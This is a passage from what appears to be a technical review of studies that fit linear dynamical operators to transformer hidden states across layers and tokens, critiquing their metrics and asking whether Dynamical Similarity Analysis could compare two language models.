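The experiment shows that a small transformer can learn a delay embedding, but it does not compare the rules of the two architectures. The neighbour overlap measures shape, and the study explicitly left out DSA because it focused on prediction. DSA would have been hard to interpret here anyway. If two networks reconstruct the Lorenz attractor, each network's activity on it is conjugate to the Lorenz system and therefore to the other's activity. A low DSA distance would reflect the shared source of their inputs, even if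 one network found the hidden variables by attention and the other by recurrence. For the LRU, we can instead read A and B directly from the weights, but a transformer has no such matrices because its attention weights change with the text.

### Operators fitted across layers

Early work that treated layers as time steps was mainly descriptive. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured how fast and in what direction the hidden state moves through the layers of Llama 3.1. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) fitted a single matrix to each group of tokens in image models to describe how their states change from one layer to the next.

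Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, did the same for language models, with one rank-100 operator for each topic. They used seven base models, four from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and three from the Llama 3 family (1 to 8 billion). The topics were the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, with 100 prompts each.

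In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the operator predicted the next layer's hidden state with an average error of 18 per cent of the state's size. It explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the middle layers, 73 per cent in the last step and none in the first. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the map between layers is nearly linear except at the first and last steps.

The evidence for a common linear rule is weaker than the 99 per cent suggests, because each layer changes the hidden state only a little. On five subjects, the operator's error was 0.190, while assuming no change gave 0.245. Kayal and Dashti calculate explained variance as one minus the squared error, so these averages correspond to 96 and 94 per cent. Kernel DMD had an error of at least 0.64, much worse than assuming no change. They take this as support for the linear model, but it shows that the kernel fits failed,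 not whether a better nonlinear model would help.

Topics were compared by measuring the angles between the subspaces spanned by the 50 strongest modes of each operator. A topic's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad field, such as the humanities, in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent by chance. When each topic's prompts were split in half, 97 per cent of topics were their own nearest match. The other six models gave similar results.

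These subspaces are reliable signatures of a topic, but they may reflect little of the dynamics. The distance ignores the eigenvalues, so it would be zero for two topics whose modes differ only in growth rate. The results were also nearly the same with all 100 modes, in which case the subspace no longer depends on which eigenvectors the operator has. Since successive hidden states are similar, that subspace should be close to the space of the 100 largest activity patterns, which we could find without pairing the layers. Kayal and Dashti did not apply a shape measure to the data, and they acknowledge that one might recover the same structure. They also compared topics only within each model, not across models.

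In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate linear operator to each layer, which allows the update rule to differ between layers. In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, the error of the linear fit was 45 per cent of the size of the layer's update in early layers and 72 per cent in late ones, with both measured after whitening. Even a separate matrix for each layer left much of the update unexplained, although Kim and colleagues warn that the ratio can also be high when the update is tiny.

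The main aim was to predict, before training, which transformers would become unstable, using the share of eigenvalues with magnitudes between 0.90 and 1.05. On one task, this share ranked unstable runs above stable ones with an AUROC of 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all 81 unstable runs came from networks without normalisation layers, which keep activity at a standard scale. All 130 networks with these layers trained stably, and only 3 without them did. Knowing only whether a network had these layers would give an AUROC of about 0.989.

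An intervention gives better evidence that the eigenvalues matter. In networks without normalisation, penalising the spectrum during training reduced the share of unstable runs from 67 to 12.5 per cent, with 24 runs per condition.

### Operators fitted across tokens

*ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fitted operators to the last layer's hidden states, recorded as models wrote out their reasoning. It lifted the states with a small neural network, which was trained once and then frozen so that later checkpoints could be compared in the same coordinates. It summarised each operator by the variance of its eigenvalues' magnitudes, and interprets a low variance as rigid computation.

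In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, this variance fell rapidly within the first 50 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with images. The randomness of the models' word choice fell at the same time. Rewarding higher variance kept both from collapsing and improved accuracy by about 10 per cent relative to ordinary training.

The variance of the eigenvalues is a useful training signal but a poor measure of whether two checkpoints follow the same rule. A system with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5 has the same variance as one with eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.1, although the first holds information far longer. The operator also has no input term, and each checkpoint produced its own text, so more repetitive text could lower the variance even if the model's response to any given text had not changed. Running all checkpoints on the same text would distinguish a change in the text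 from a change in the model's response.

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, also reduced activity during text generation to one number, a composite measure inspired by neuroscience. This measure was higher for structured reasoning than for repetitive or noisy text. As with topics, differences in the text itself may account for part of the result.

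### DSA and language models

Ostrow and colleagues (2023) stressed that DSA applies to any dynamical system, including generative transformers, but they had not tested it on one. Later work offers little support for this so far. The language-model studies above fitted operators to hidden states and got reproducible results, but none used DSA, InputDSA or a spectral distance to compare two models. Published comparisons of this kind appear scarce.

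Some related studies leave the question open for transformers. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, trained transformers and several recurrent architectures on 43 visual memory tasks, but the DSA results they report are for LSTMs, a gated recurrent architecture. They took recurrent weights trained on symbolic descriptions of images, froze them, and retrained the input and output weights on the images themselves. In most settings, the resulting dynamics were at least as close to those of networks trained on images throughout as those networks' dynamics were to each other. Networks with untrained recurrent weights were much further away, so DSA could detect a difference in this setting. Guilhot and colleagues report DSA results on Mamba, but Mamba, unlike a transformer, has a hidden state of fixed size.

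The easiest first test for a transformer would be to compare two checkpoints from one training run, which share a tokenizer, width and depth. The test also needs a known change to the computation. We could easily make one by preventing one copy of a model from attending to tokens more than ten places back. A useful score should separate this copy from the original more than it separates the original's hidden states on two sets of passages. Applying a shape measure to the same hidden states would show whether the operators add anything.
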